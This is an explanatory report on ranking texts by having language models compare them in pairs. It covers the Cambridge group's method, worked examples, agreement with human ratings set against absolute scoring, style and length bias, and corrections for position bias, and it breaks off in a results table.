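# Mark Gales and colleagues on judging text with language models by pairwise comparison

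## How a language model ranks texts by comparing them in pairs

Comparative assessment rates texts automatically by asking a large language model (LLM) which of two texts is better in a named respect, then combining its answers for many pairs into a ranking. An LLM is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which words come next, and one used to rate texts is called an LLM judge. The usual alternative is absolute scoring, in which the judge sees one text at a time and gives it a mark, for example from 1 to 10.

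Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, made the first broad study of the method as a way to evaluate machine-written text. Other groups were trying pairwise comparisons on search results and chatbots at about the same time. Liusie and colleagues presented the paper in March 2024 at EACL, the European conference on computational linguistics. All three researchers worked in Cambridge University's engineering department, at the ALTA Institute for automated language teaching and assessment. Mark Gales was one of the institute's first principal investigators in 2013, according to Cambridge Language Sciences' *New institute for Automated Language Teaching and Assessment (ALTA)*. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the university department that runs its exam boards, funded the work and also funds ALTA's doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

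Gales and his colleagues wanted a way to check the output of systems that write summaries, dialogue replies, or sentences that put a set of facts into words. The standard method is to have people rate the output, which is slow, laborious and expensive. Automatic measures are quicker but narrower. ROUGE counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, so somebody has to write the reference first. Other tools need no reference but measure only one quality. Some, for example, generate questions to test whether a summary agrees with its source, but they don't measure whether the summary is engaging.

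Absolute scoring by a language model has neither restriction. It works zero-shot, meaning without training on examples of the task, and the user can name any quality in the prompt. But in 2023 Liusie and colleagues judged that such scoring was often effective only with models of at least 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Many users could reach models of that size only through a company's interface. The researchers asked whether a much smaller, freely downloadable model would judge well if given an easier question.

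### Comparative judgement before language models

The idea of asking for comparisons comes from research on human judges, who often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to mark each one. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, trace that claim to the American psychologist Louis Thurstone, who turned comparisons into a form of measurement.

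Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens of handwriting several times will not always choose the same one. Each specimen makes a slightly different impression every time, and Thurstone described these impressions as a bell curve around a typical value. The further apart two specimens are in quality, the less their curves overlap and the more often the better one wins, so the proportion of wins measures the distance between them. In the simplest version of the law, all the curves have the same width. A specimen that wins half of its comparisons with another is then level with it, and one that wins 84 per cent lies about 1.4 standard deviations above it.

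British examination boards began using the method in the 1990s. Bramley (2007), in *Paired comparison methods*, describes studies in which examiners compared scripts at the same grade boundary from different boards to find out whether the boards held to the same standard. The method appealed because an examiner's severity does not affect the result, since a harsh judge may think both scripts poor and still pick the same one as a lenient judge. In *Let's stop marking exams*, Pollitt (2004), then at Cambridge's examinations syndicate, proposed replacing marks with comparisons altogether, arguing that every judgement is relative. On this account, an examiner who marks a script against a written grade description is comparing it with other scripts, remembered or imagined, and different examiners have different ones in mind.

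Exam researchers have reservations too. Bramley calls the task tedious and time-consuming, and doubts that successive judgements are independent, since judges are likely to remember a script they have already seen. Walland and Benton, who work for the body that funded Gales's group, planned 20 judgements per essay in their own trial and warn that quicker decisions may not make up for so many readings. Comparative judgement also pools the opinions of several markers and asks for an overall impression instead of a sum of small marks, and they suggest that either feature could explain some of the reliability that people credit to comparing.

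These arguments apply only partly to language models. The point about harsh and lenient examiners matters much less, because a single model that scores every text with the same severity doesn't change the ranking. Choosing between two texts may still be easier than scoring one for a model, as it is for a person, and Liusie and colleagues treated this as a question for experiment. Comparison by a model also pools judgements. In a full round of comparisons among 16 summaries, each summary is judged 30 times, whereas basic absolute scoring judges it only once.

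The technique has since returned to education, where it came from. Raina and Gales used it in 2024 to rank 658 reading-comprehension questions by difficulty, according to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026). *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes how No More Marking first asked models to mark pupils' writing, found baffling errors, and switched to asking them to compare pieces in pairs. No More Marking now recommends that schools give 90 per cent of the judgements to AI and 10 per cent to teachers.

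### The method step by step

A user might want to rank N summaries of a news article for consistency, meaning how well they keep to what the article states. The prompt contains the article, two of the summaries, labelled "Summary A" and "Summary B", and the question "Which Summary is more consistent, Summary A or Summary B?" To rank for another quality, the user replaces "consistent" with a word such as "engaging", and for dialogue the user replaces "summary" with "response". Liusie and colleagues tried two such wordings and kept both plain so that the method would move to new tasks without much adjustment.

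A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of its prompt, and where the software exposes these numbers the judgement can come straight from them. With text i in the first place and text j in the second, the probability that i is better is

p_ij = P(Summary A) / (P(Summary A) + P(Summary B))

If the model gives "Summary A" a probability of 0.30 and "Summary B" 0.10, then p_ij is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The division leaves out the other 0.60, which is the probability of continuations that begin differently.

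Liusie (2024) connects this number with Thurstone's model in *Analysing and Mitigating Classification Bias for Text-based Foundation Models*, a doctoral thesis that Gales supervised. With human judges, a researcher would estimate the chance that i beats j by collecting many verdicts on the same pair and counting how often i wins. The language model's probability provides such an estimate in a single call, though the estimate may be wrong.

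Some commercial models return only text, not probabilities. The user can then ask the same question K times, sampling a new answer each time, and estimate the probability as the share of answers that favour i. If 15 of 20 answers favour i, the estimate is again 0.75, but it takes 20 times as many calls.

Next comes a hard decision. If p_ij is above 0.5, text i wins the comparison; otherwise text j wins. In the full procedure every pair goes to the judge twice, once in each order, because models are prone to position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever text stands first, or second, in the prompt. Each text then receives a win ratio:

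win ratio = comparisons won / comparisons in which the text took part

Sorting the texts by win ratio produces the ranking. This step is necessary because single decisions can contradict each other. A judge may place the first text above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first, and no ranking agrees with all three decisions. The win ratio is a compromise between them, and in this example it makes the three texts equal.

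### A worked example

Three summaries, X, Y and Z, give six ordered comparisons. The probabilities below are invented.

| First in the prompt | Second in the prompt | Probability that the first is better | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 0.90 | X |
| Y | X | 0.20 | X |
| X | Z | 0.80 | X |
| Z | X | 0.30 | X |
| Y | Z | 0.85 | Y |
| Z | Y | 0.55 | Z |

Each summary takes part in four comparisons. X beats both others in both orders, so its win ratio is 4/4. Y and Z lose to X every time and each win one of their two comparisons with each other, so each has a win ratio of 1/4. X therefore ranks first, and Y and Z are tied.

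The win ratio ties Y and Z because it ignores the size of the judge's probabilities. The probability in favour of Y was 0.85 when Y stood first, and the probability in favour of Z was only 0.55 when Z stood first, but a cut at 0.5 counts each as one win. Another score, the average probability, skips the cut and takes the mean of a text's probabilities over all its comparisons. Liusie describes the win ratio as the "hard" version of this score. Y's probabilities are 0.10 and 0.20 against X, and 0.85 and 0.45 against Z, so its mean is 0.40. The mean is 0.30 for Z and 0.80 for X, so Y now ranks above Z. The 2023 paper ranked texts by win ratio for simplicity, while the group's later statistical models start from the probabilities.

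To find out whether a ranking is any good, the researchers compare it with one from human ratings, and their measure is the Spearman correlation. For each text, take the difference d between its two ranks, square it, and add up the squares. With N texts and no ties,

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (N × (N² − 1))

This report multiplies the correlation by 100, so 100 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −100 means the reverse order. Suppose people rank the three summaries X, Y, Z and a judge ranks them X, Z, Y. The differences in rank are 0, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/24, which is reported as 50. The average probabilities in the example give the same order as the people did, so their correlation is 100. The win ratios tie Y and Z for second and third place, so their correlation is about 87.

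With only three texts and no ties, the measure can take just four values (100, 50, −50 and −100), so the result for one article is weak evidence of how well the judge ranks texts. Researchers therefore calculate it for each article and average over many. SummEval, one of the main test sets in this work, has 100 articles with 16 machine summaries each. The measure also depends only on the order of the texts, so a judge that orders them correctly gets 100 even if its scores make a small difference in quality look large.

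### Cost and stated limits

Each of the N texts can come first in the prompt, followed by any of the other N − 1. A full set of comparisons therefore takes N(N − 1) calls to the model, while absolute scoring takes N.

| Texts to rank | Calls for absolute scoring | Calls for all comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 16 | 16 | 240 |
| 1,056 | 1,056 | 1,114,080 |

For all of SummEval, this comes to 24,000 comparisons for each quality, while absolute scoring needs 1,600 calls. Each comparison also needs a longer prompt because it contains two texts. The bottom row matches the size of HANNA, a collection of machine-written stories that Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) used in a follow-up, *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*. They sampled 200,000 comparisons for it and did not attempt the full set. Much of a full set adds little information. By Pollitt's figures, a comparison that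 one script would win nine times in ten provides only 36 per cent as much information as an even match. This is one reason the group later looked for ways to use fewer comparisons.

In the first experiments, Liusie and colleagues used open models of at most 13 billion parameters, from the FlanT5 and Llama2-chat families, because the number of comparisons made larger commercial models too expensive. They expected larger models to do better still but did not test this. No test set had more than 16 candidates for one context, and they caution that the method may not scale beyond that. They add that it could fail on some tasks and that users should analyse its behaviour carefully before relying on it.

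Liusie's thesis identifies two further gaps. The judge must choose a winner and cannot declare a tie or report uncertainty. The thesis also corrects only for position bias, so a judge that favours long answers or a certain style of writing will still favour them whichever order the texts appear in. Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues advised users to keep human evaluation alongside automatic evaluation because a model may mark down a style that is acceptable for the task, and human raters can notice this.

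## Agreement with human ratings: pairwise comparison against absolute scoring

Liusie and colleagues found that small language models agreed with human ratings much more closely when comparing pairs of texts than when marking texts one at a time. Later experiments showed that much of this gap probably came from a crude way of collecting marks, and that for stronger judges the advantage of comparison varies with the task and sometimes disappears.

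### The first results

The researchers gave both tasks to six open models: FlanT5 in four sizes, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, and Llama2-chat with 7 billion and 13 billion. For absolute scoring, they prompted the models for a mark between 1 and 10, and for comparison, they had the models judge the full set of pairs. The texts, which people had already rated, came from four collections.

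| Data set | Texts | Qualities that people rated |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 100 articles, 16 summaries each | Coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance |
| Podcast | 179 podcasts, 15 summaries each | Overall quality |
| TopicalChat | 60 dialogues, 6 replies each | Coherence, continuity, engagingness, naturalness |
| WebNLG | 223 sets of facts, 8 texts each | Fluency, grammar, meaning |

On SummEval, FlanT5-3B (3 billion parameters) reached a Spearman correlation with human ratings of coherence of 51.2 using pairwise comparison, but only 14.5 using absolute scoring. ChatGPT, a far larger commercial model, reached 45.1 using absolute scoring in another group's test, which used more detailed prompts. FlanT5-3B's comparisons also correlated better with human ratings than ChatGPT's scores did on consistency and relevance, but not on fluency.

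The podcast results show a similar gap. When ranking the summaries of a single podcast, Llama2-13B reached 45.5 by comparison and 25.3 by absolute scoring, while Llama2-7B reached 37.4 and 2.6. The researchers also ranked the systems that wrote the summaries, using results from all the podcasts together. Llama2-7B did about equally well both ways, with 88.2 by comparison and 88.5 by absolute scoring. Its absolute scores evidently held some information about quality, but they were too coarse or too noisy to rank a handful of summaries of one podcast.

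On TopicalChat, every model except the smallest did better by comparison on all four qualities. FlanT5-11B rose from 4.3 to 54.7 on engagingness.

WebNLG is the main exception. Its texts put a list of facts into sentences, and judging their meaning requires checking the sentences against the list. On this quality, FlanT5-3B scored 12.8 with pairwise comparison and 38.5 with absolute scoring, and the other three models with 7 billion parameters or fewer also did worse with comparison. The two largest models did better with comparison: FlanT5-11B rose from 20.8 to 52.4 and Llama2-13B from 5.6 to 53.5. Liusie and colleagues suggest that only larger models can understand such lists, but that does not explain why FlanT5-3B did fairly well when it saw one text at a time. For a small model on a hard task, comparing two texts may be harder than scoring one.

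The SummEval figures for FlanT5-220M support neither method. They are identical to the last decimal under comparison and absolute scoring on all four qualities, which looks like a copying error.

### Was the baseline fair?

The two methods differed in more than the question they put to the model. For absolute scoring, the software drew each mark at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, and the paper mentions no averaging over repeated draws. The comparison method avoided this randomness by reading the probabilities of the two answers directly. With 16 summaries and only ten possible whole-number marks, absolute scoring also had to give some summaries the same mark. Comparison used 15 times as many calls to the model.

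G-Eval, a method that Yang Liu and colleagues published in 2023, removes the lottery and most of the ties without comparing anything. It uses a detailed prompt for each quality and then averages over the probabilities of the marks:

expected mark = sum of (mark × probability of that mark)

Suppose a judge gives one summary a probability of 0.6 for a 7 and 0.4 for an 8, and another summary 0.6 for a 7 and 0.4 for a 6. The most likely mark is 7 for both, but the expected marks are 7.4 and 6.6, so using expected marks breaks the tie.

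Liusie and colleagues ran G-Eval on SummEval with the same models they used for pairwise comparison. Llama2-13B scored 53.2 on coherence with G-Eval, well above its 40.9 with pairwise comparison, and Llama2-7B scored higher with G-Eval on three of the four qualities. The averages over all four qualities, calculated here from the paper's figures, show how much the better choice of method depends on the model.

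| Judge | Absolute scoring | G-Eval | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | 13.4 | 18.3 | 43.9 |
| FlanT5-11B | 5.2 | 26.3 | 38.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.8 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Llama2-13B | 6.8 | 35.4 | 39.2 |

G-Eval closes nearly all of the gap for Llama2-7B, almost 90 per cent of it for Llama2-13B, about 60 per cent for FlanT5-11B, and only a sixth for FlanT5-3B. G-Eval changes both the prompt and how the scores are treated, so these figures don't show how much each change contributes.

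Even for FlanT5-3B, the difficulty seems to be giving marks, not judging a text by itself. GPTScore, another method in the same experiment, doesn't require the model to give a mark. It gives the model the article and an instruction, and uses the probability the model assigns to the summary's words as the score. With FlanT5-3B, its agreement with human ratings averaged 41.8 over the four qualities, close to the 43.9 from pairwise comparison, although the model saw only one summary at a time.

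Pairwise comparison makes more calls than absolute scoring, but the extra calls explain only a small part of FlanT5-3B's advantage on coherence. Liusie and colleagues also had the model compare just two summaries, in both orders, which takes one call per summary, as absolute scoring does. Its choices matched the human ratings for 68.0 per cent of pairs. This rose to 70.9 per cent with all 240 comparisons among 16 summaries. Absolute scoring's Spearman correlation of 14.5 corresponds to ordering roughly 55 per cent of pairs correctly, assuming bell-shaped scores without ties.

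Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested more directly how to treat marks. Their judges chose the better of two answers on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 questions with a preferred and a rejected answer, and on MT-Bench, which holds chatbot answers that people have compared. Both methods took two calls per pair of answers, one for each answer in absolute scoring and one for each order in comparison. Averaging the possible judgements, weighted by their probabilities, beat taking the most likely judgement in 92 of 120 cases.

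In absolute scoring, ties account for most of the difference in accuracy between using the most likely mark and using the average mark. On RewardBench, the most likely mark on a nine-point scale was the same for both answers in 35 per cent of pairs with Llama-3.1-8B and 17 per cent with GPT-4o. The average mark still picked the right answer in about 70 per cent of those tied pairs, and in the remaining pairs the two methods were about equally accurate. With 99 marks instead of nine, the most likely mark still tied 24 per cent of pairs for Llama and 20 per cent for GPT-4o.

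When judges answered without first writing out their reasoning, pairwise comparison still gave a slightly higher percentage of correct choices than the averaged mark, but only for the stronger judge.

| Judge | Test set | Averaged mark | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 88.0 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 83.2 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 79.3 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 81.5 | 76.5 |

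Llama-3.1-8B compared texts better when it wrote out its reasoning, but its best comparison results, 74.2 and 80.0, were still below those from its averaged absolute scores. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend comparison for large judges and absolute scoring for small ones. Their explanation is that a judge needs more ability to use a second text, which would also fit the results for meaning on WebNLG. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, comparison was the method that made small models useful.

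### Does comparison amplify bias?

Agreement with human ratings on ordinary texts does not show which qualities a judge responds to. Language models tend to favour long answers and an authoritative tone, and Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, argue that putting two answers side by side makes this worse. They compare the judge to an interviewer who sees two candidates together and hires the more fluent speaker for a job that needs technical skill, because the difference in fluency is easier to notice.

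They tested the idea on 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction, while the other looks polished but departs from it. For comparison, they used 1,131 human judgements from MT-Bench as the ordinary case. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the human ones.

| Judge | LLMBar, absolute | LLMBar, pairwise | MT-Bench, absolute | MT-Bench, pairwise |
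|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Pairwise comparison was always less accurate than absolute scoring on the adversarial pairs and more accurate on the ordinary ones. When GPT-3.5 compared the LLMBar pairs, it did worse than the 50% expected by chance. Comparison's disadvantage on the adversarial pairs was smaller for stronger judges, falling from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o.

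The table's MT-Bench result is less sound than its LLMBar result, because the absolute judge used plain marks on MT-Bench, which often tie, and averaged marks on LLMBar. Wang and colleagues got 83.2 per cent agreement on MT-Bench from GPT-4o's averaged marks, though they kept only the pairs on which people were unanimous. The table therefore probably understates how well absolute scoring does on MT-Bench. Ties from plain marks don't affect absolute scoring's win on the adversarial pairs in LLMBar.

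Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise choices. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer and then chose it anyway. This suggested a hybrid method, PREPAIR, in which the model first writes an assessment of each answer without seeing the other, then picks a winner using both answers and both assessments. The assessments can be stored, so each answer needs only one, however many comparisons it enters.

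On LLMBar, PREPAIR raised GPT-3.5 from 36.1 to 54.2 per cent and GPT-4o-mini from 68.0 to 78.1. Most of the gain came from assessing each answer in isolation, since the two models reached only 37.6 and 68.7 when they wrote the same kind of assessments with both answers in view. GPT-4o rose only from 85.9 to 86.2 and did no better with isolated assessments than with joint ones. PREPAIR improves resistance to polished but wrong answers but loses some accuracy on ordinary pairs, where GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 each dropped by about 3 points.

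Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured how much style alone affects pairwise comparison and absolute scoring. They took pairs of MT-Bench answers, recorded which one the judge preferred, and told another model to rewrite the loser to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing any facts, even to correct mistakes. When the judge evaluated the pair again, its preference flipped in about 35 per cent of cases with pairwise comparison and about 9 per cent with absolute scoring. The four judges were open models from the Llama and Qwen families, and the larger ones were not consistently more resistant. The pairwise rate was 33 per cent for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 38 per cent for one with 70 billion.

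A flip in this test shows that the judge changed its choice, but the first choice may have been wrong. Tripathi and colleagues therefore added a test with known right answers, using prompts with three formatting rules that a program can check. When both answers obeyed all the rules, and so should have tied, absolute scoring gave them equal scores in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. The pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent and otherwise picked a winner, often because of its style.

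In another part of the test, one answer broke some of the rules, and the two largest judges usually detected this under either method. This suggests that absolute scores don't resist style simply because they miss differences between answers. When the researchers gave the rule-breaking answer a more assertive tone, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially where the answer broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of absolute scoring stayed about the same.

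Some evidence on deliberate manipulation, however, favors pairwise comparison. Raina, Liusie and Gales found in 2024 that absolute scoring was easier to manipulate than pairwise comparison, and a 2026 survey, *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, also describes pairwise ranking as more resistant.

### Stronger judges

Comparison still tends to beat absolute scoring with more capable models, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the task and the form of absolute scoring. Essay marking is a task that favours comparison. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o, compare essays by school pupils and by learners of English. One rival method used a single mark, and another combined separate marks for several traits.

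With GPT-4o as the judge, the Spearman correlation on the pupils' essays was 73.2 for LCES and 58.9 for the better absolute method. On the learners' essays the lead was smaller, at 73.0 against 69.5. That lead looks larger, at 11 points, on the paper's main measure, which depends on exact agreement on marks and so is also lowered when a judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient. Mistral-7B, an older model, did worse on the learners' essays by pairwise comparison than by absolute scoring, at 57.9 against 66.9.

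The gain in LCES comes from more than comparison. The system feeds a numerical summary of each essay's text into a small neural network and trains the network to reproduce the outcomes of 5,000 sampled comparisons, so what it learns about one essay can help it score a similar one. Shibata and Miyamura did not train the same network on absolute marks, so their results do not separate the effect of asking for comparisons from the effect of the network.

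*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that comparison clearly outperformed an unusual form of scoring on legal work. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce documents for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers then either compared the documents or scored them with an expert rubric, a list of specific points to award and deduct. The lawyers recovered the intended order with a correlation of 90.8 by comparison and 15.0 by rubric. All eight language models tested also recovered the order better by comparison. GPT-5.4's rankings correlated with the lawyers' at 37.5 by comparison and 20.0 by rubric.

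Two features of the study limit how far this result applies to ordinary marks. For GPT-5.4, the rubric's deductions cancelled the extra points that better documents earned, and its rubric scores improved substantially once the researchers removed the deductions. Better documents were also longer. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues reversed which document in each pair was longer and estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length, though a thorough legal analysis may need to be longer. The 2026 survey of legal grading also cites a case in which pairwise comparison, with the rubric in the prompt, only matched absolute grading on American exams.

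Comparisons can also be used to train a judge that scores texts one at a time. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five language models compare news posts by how strongly a given reader would react, then trained a model with 9 billion parameters on the resulting rankings. This model predicted readers' own ratings of their emotional arousal with an average error 15.7 per cent lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the best general model on that measure. On another of the three emotional ratings, its lead over GPT-5.4 was negligible. Because the smaller model was trained for the task and the general models were not, its lead is not evidence that pairwise comparison works better than absolute scoring.

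Tests of the two methods in Romanian gave mixed results for Google's Gemini models. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, used official documents to build 100 pairs of items for each of three qualities, and two native speakers chose the better item in each pair. For the relevance of an answer to its question, switching from absolute scoring to comparison raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the speakers from 83 to 90 per cent but lowered the newer Gemini 3 Pro's from 83 to 80. For faithfulness to the source, the methods were within one point of each other for all three models tested. With so few pairs, these differences may be due to chance, and Gemini itself had written the answers. On faithfulness, breaking an answer into separate statements and checking each against the source did better than either method, reaching 96 per cent agreement with Gemini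 2.5 Pro.

The third quality was the relevance of a source extract. The judge had to prefer a clean extract to one with an unrelated page added. Gemini 3 Pro reached 90 per cent agreement by either method in English. It almost always failed in Romanian, with 0 per cent agreement by marks and 8 per cent by comparison, so switching from marking to comparing did not fix the problem.

In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (November 2026) tested twelve open models as judges of replies to online hate speech. Agreement with experts was low under both methods, but absolute scoring was clearly better in some set-ups. For coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B reached a chance-corrected agreement with experts of 0.35 when the researchers converted its scores into preferences, and 0.25 when it compared the replies directly (1 would be perfect agreement).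 However, the experts had only given scores, and the researchers derived the "correct" preferences from those. As a result, half of the coherence pairs were ties, which puts a judge that is reluctant to declare ties at a disadvantage.

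## Order-swap tests: position bias and its correction

A reliable judge should choose the same text whichever one comes first in the prompt. To test this, researchers present every pair in both orders and count how often the first text wins. Each text comes first as often as second, so differences in quality cancel out, and a judge without position bias picks the first text 50% of the time.

Liusie and colleagues ran the test on SummEval with two wordings of the prompt. The second put the label "Passage" before the article and added "relative to the passage" to the question. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first text won.

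| Judge | Wording | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | 1 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| FlanT5-3B | 2 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| FlanT5-11B | 1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| FlanT5-11B | 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Llama2-7B | 1 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Llama2-7B | 2 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Llama2-13B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
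| Llama2-13B | 2 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

Most of the judges favoured the second text, and FlanT5-11B chose the first in only 13 to 26 per cent of cases. A small change in the prompt's wording raised Llama2-7B's rate of choosing the first text on coherence from 41 to 68 per cent, so a bias measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

Liusie and colleagues write that some set-ups picked the first text 80 per cent of the time, but none came near that share on SummEval, where FlanT5-11B picked the second text about 80 per cent of the time. First-text shares above 80 per cent appear only in their results for meaning on WebNLG, where FlanT5-3B and Llama2-7B chose the first text in 85 to 98 per cent of cases. The direction of the bias can also change with the task. Llama2-13B leaned towards the second text on SummEval but chose the first in 62 to 74 per cent of comparisons on TopicalChat.

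FlanT5-3B and Llama2-7B also did poorly at ranking the WebNLG texts on meaning, but position bias was probably a symptom of this and not the cause. A judge that can barely tell two texts apart will choose mostly by their positions. Correcting for the bias left FlanT5-3B's accuracy close to chance, at 51.8 per cent before the correction and 51.3 per cent after.

### Why using both orders is not enough

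A full round of comparisons includes both orders of each pair, so no text gains an advantage from its position. A strong bias can still hide real differences in quality. In this example, which uses invented probabilities, a judge that strongly favours whichever text comes second compares three texts, A, B and C.

| First | Second | Probability that the first is better | Winner at a threshold of 0.50 | Winner at a threshold of 0.30 |
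|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.45 | B | A |
| B | A | 0.20 | A | A |
| A | C | 0.48 | C | A |
| C | A | 0.15 | A | A |
| B | C | 0.40 | C | B |
| C | B | 0.20 | B | B |

At the usual threshold of 0.50, the second text always wins. Each of the three texts wins the two comparisons where it comes second and loses the other two, so all have a win ratio of 2/4. Yet the judge gave A a probability of 0.45 when A came before B, and gave B only 0.20 when B came before A. These probabilities favor A, but the win ratios don't reflect this because the threshold counts both as losses.

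At a threshold of 0.30, half of the first-placed texts win. The win ratios become 4/4 for A, 2/4 for B and 0/4 for C, which gives a complete ranking.

Liusie notes in his thesis that strong bias may affect the average probability less than the win ratio. In the example, the average probability without correction is about 0.65 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.37 for C.

### Moving the threshold

The 2023 paper corrects the bias by reweighting the judge's probabilities with a single positive number, α:

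corrected p = αp / (αp + 1 − p)

The corrected value is above 0.5 exactly when p is above 1/(1 + α), so reweighting has the same effect on wins and losses as moving the threshold. A threshold of 0.30 corresponds to an α of about 2.33. The user picks the α at which the first text wins half of the comparisons. This requires a batch of the judge's answers but no human ratings, and each comparison afterwards still takes one call to the judge. The method requires access to the probabilities, and the bias figures above suggest choosing α separately for each prompt and quality.

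With all comparisons included, reweighting raised FlanT5-11B's average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 44.7 to 48.5 over ten qualities from three data sets. Its correlation for continuity on TopicalChat rose from 42.2 to 59.5. The average for FlanT5-3B, which was much less biased on most of these qualities, rose only from 44.2 to 44.4. Gains were larger when the researchers used only a small part of the comparisons.

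Reweighting multiplies the odds in favour of the first text, p/(1 − p), by the same α in every pair, so it works best when position changes the odds by the same factor every time. In the example, A's odds against B are 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, when A comes first, and 0.80/0.20, or 4, when it comes second. These odds fit a judge that favours A at 1.8 to 1 and divides the odds of whichever text comes first by 2.2. The same calculation gives a factor of 2.5 for A and C and 2.4 for B and C. All three factors are close to the α of 2.33, so one threshold corrects the whole ranking.

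This calculation needs both orders. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that under a model of this kind, the judge's preference can be separated from its position bias using both orders but not from one alone. Under the model, a verdict changes when the texts swap places if the position factor is larger than the odds in favour of the better text, so verdicts on close pairs should be the most likely to change.

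### Averaging the two orders

Permutation averaging asks about each pair in both orders and takes the mean:

averaged p_ij = (p_ij + 1 − p_ji) / 2

For A over B in the example, this gives (0.45 + 0.80)/2, or 0.625. It gives 0.665 for A over C and 0.60 for B over C, so A beats both of the others and B beats C. Averaging requires two calls per pair, but a full round of comparisons already includes both, so no extra calls are needed.

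Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, explain why averaging can do more than reweighting. They distinguish two quantities, which for pairs of texts are:

position bias = the gap between the average probabilities of the first and second positions

permutation sensitivity = the average of |p_ij − (1 − p_ji)|

Position bias is a general lean towards one position. Sensitivity measures how far the judge's answer about a pair moves when the texts change places. A judge with no sensitivity has no position bias, but a judge with no position bias can still be sensitive to order. Suppose a judge gives whichever text comes first 0.80 in both orders of one pair and 0.20 in both orders of another. Its average for the first position is 0.50, so it has no position bias and reweighting would leave it unchanged. Its sensitivity is 0.60, because in each pair the order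 alone decides the winner.

The paper's results for coherence on SummEval show the difference in practice. Accuracy is the percentage of single comparisons that matched the human ratings. Averaging reduces the sensitivity to zero by definition.

| Judge | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, reweighted | Accuracy, averaged | Sensitivity, uncorrected | Sensitivity, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
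| FlanT5-3B | 69.2 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| FlanT5-11B | 61.6 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Llama2-7B | 62.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Llama2-13B | 62.3 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

FlanT5-11B's position bias was 0.42, the same as its sensitivity, meaning that one position received about 71 per cent of the probability and the other 29. The two measures are equal only when every pair shifts in the same direction. Reweighting suits that case, and it achieved most of the gain. Llama2-7B had a position bias of only 0.09 but a sensitivity of 0.30. Its shifts went in different directions from pair to pair, so a single α could barely correct them.

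Averaging was the most accurate method for all four judges on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, it was 0.2 points less accurate than the more elaborate variant of reweighting for Llama2-7B. Some of averaging's advantage may be unrelated to bias, since it uses two readings of each pair and reweighting uses only one.

### Training a small model to imitate the average

In the teacher-student paper, the researchers avoided the second call by training a much smaller model on the averaged judgements. FlanT5-11B was the teacher, and the students were RoBERTa and DeBERTa models with 110 million or 330 million parameters. During training, a student saw a pair in either order and learned to reproduce the teacher's averaged probability. The researchers trained the students on 70 SummEval articles without human ratings, and used 10 articles for validation and 20 for the final test.

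| Accuracy | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, one order | 61.6 | 70.5 | 55.6 | 62.8 |
| Teacher, averaged | 68.9 | 79.7 | 61.4 | 67.0 |
| DeBERTa student, 330 million | 65.1 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 63.2 |

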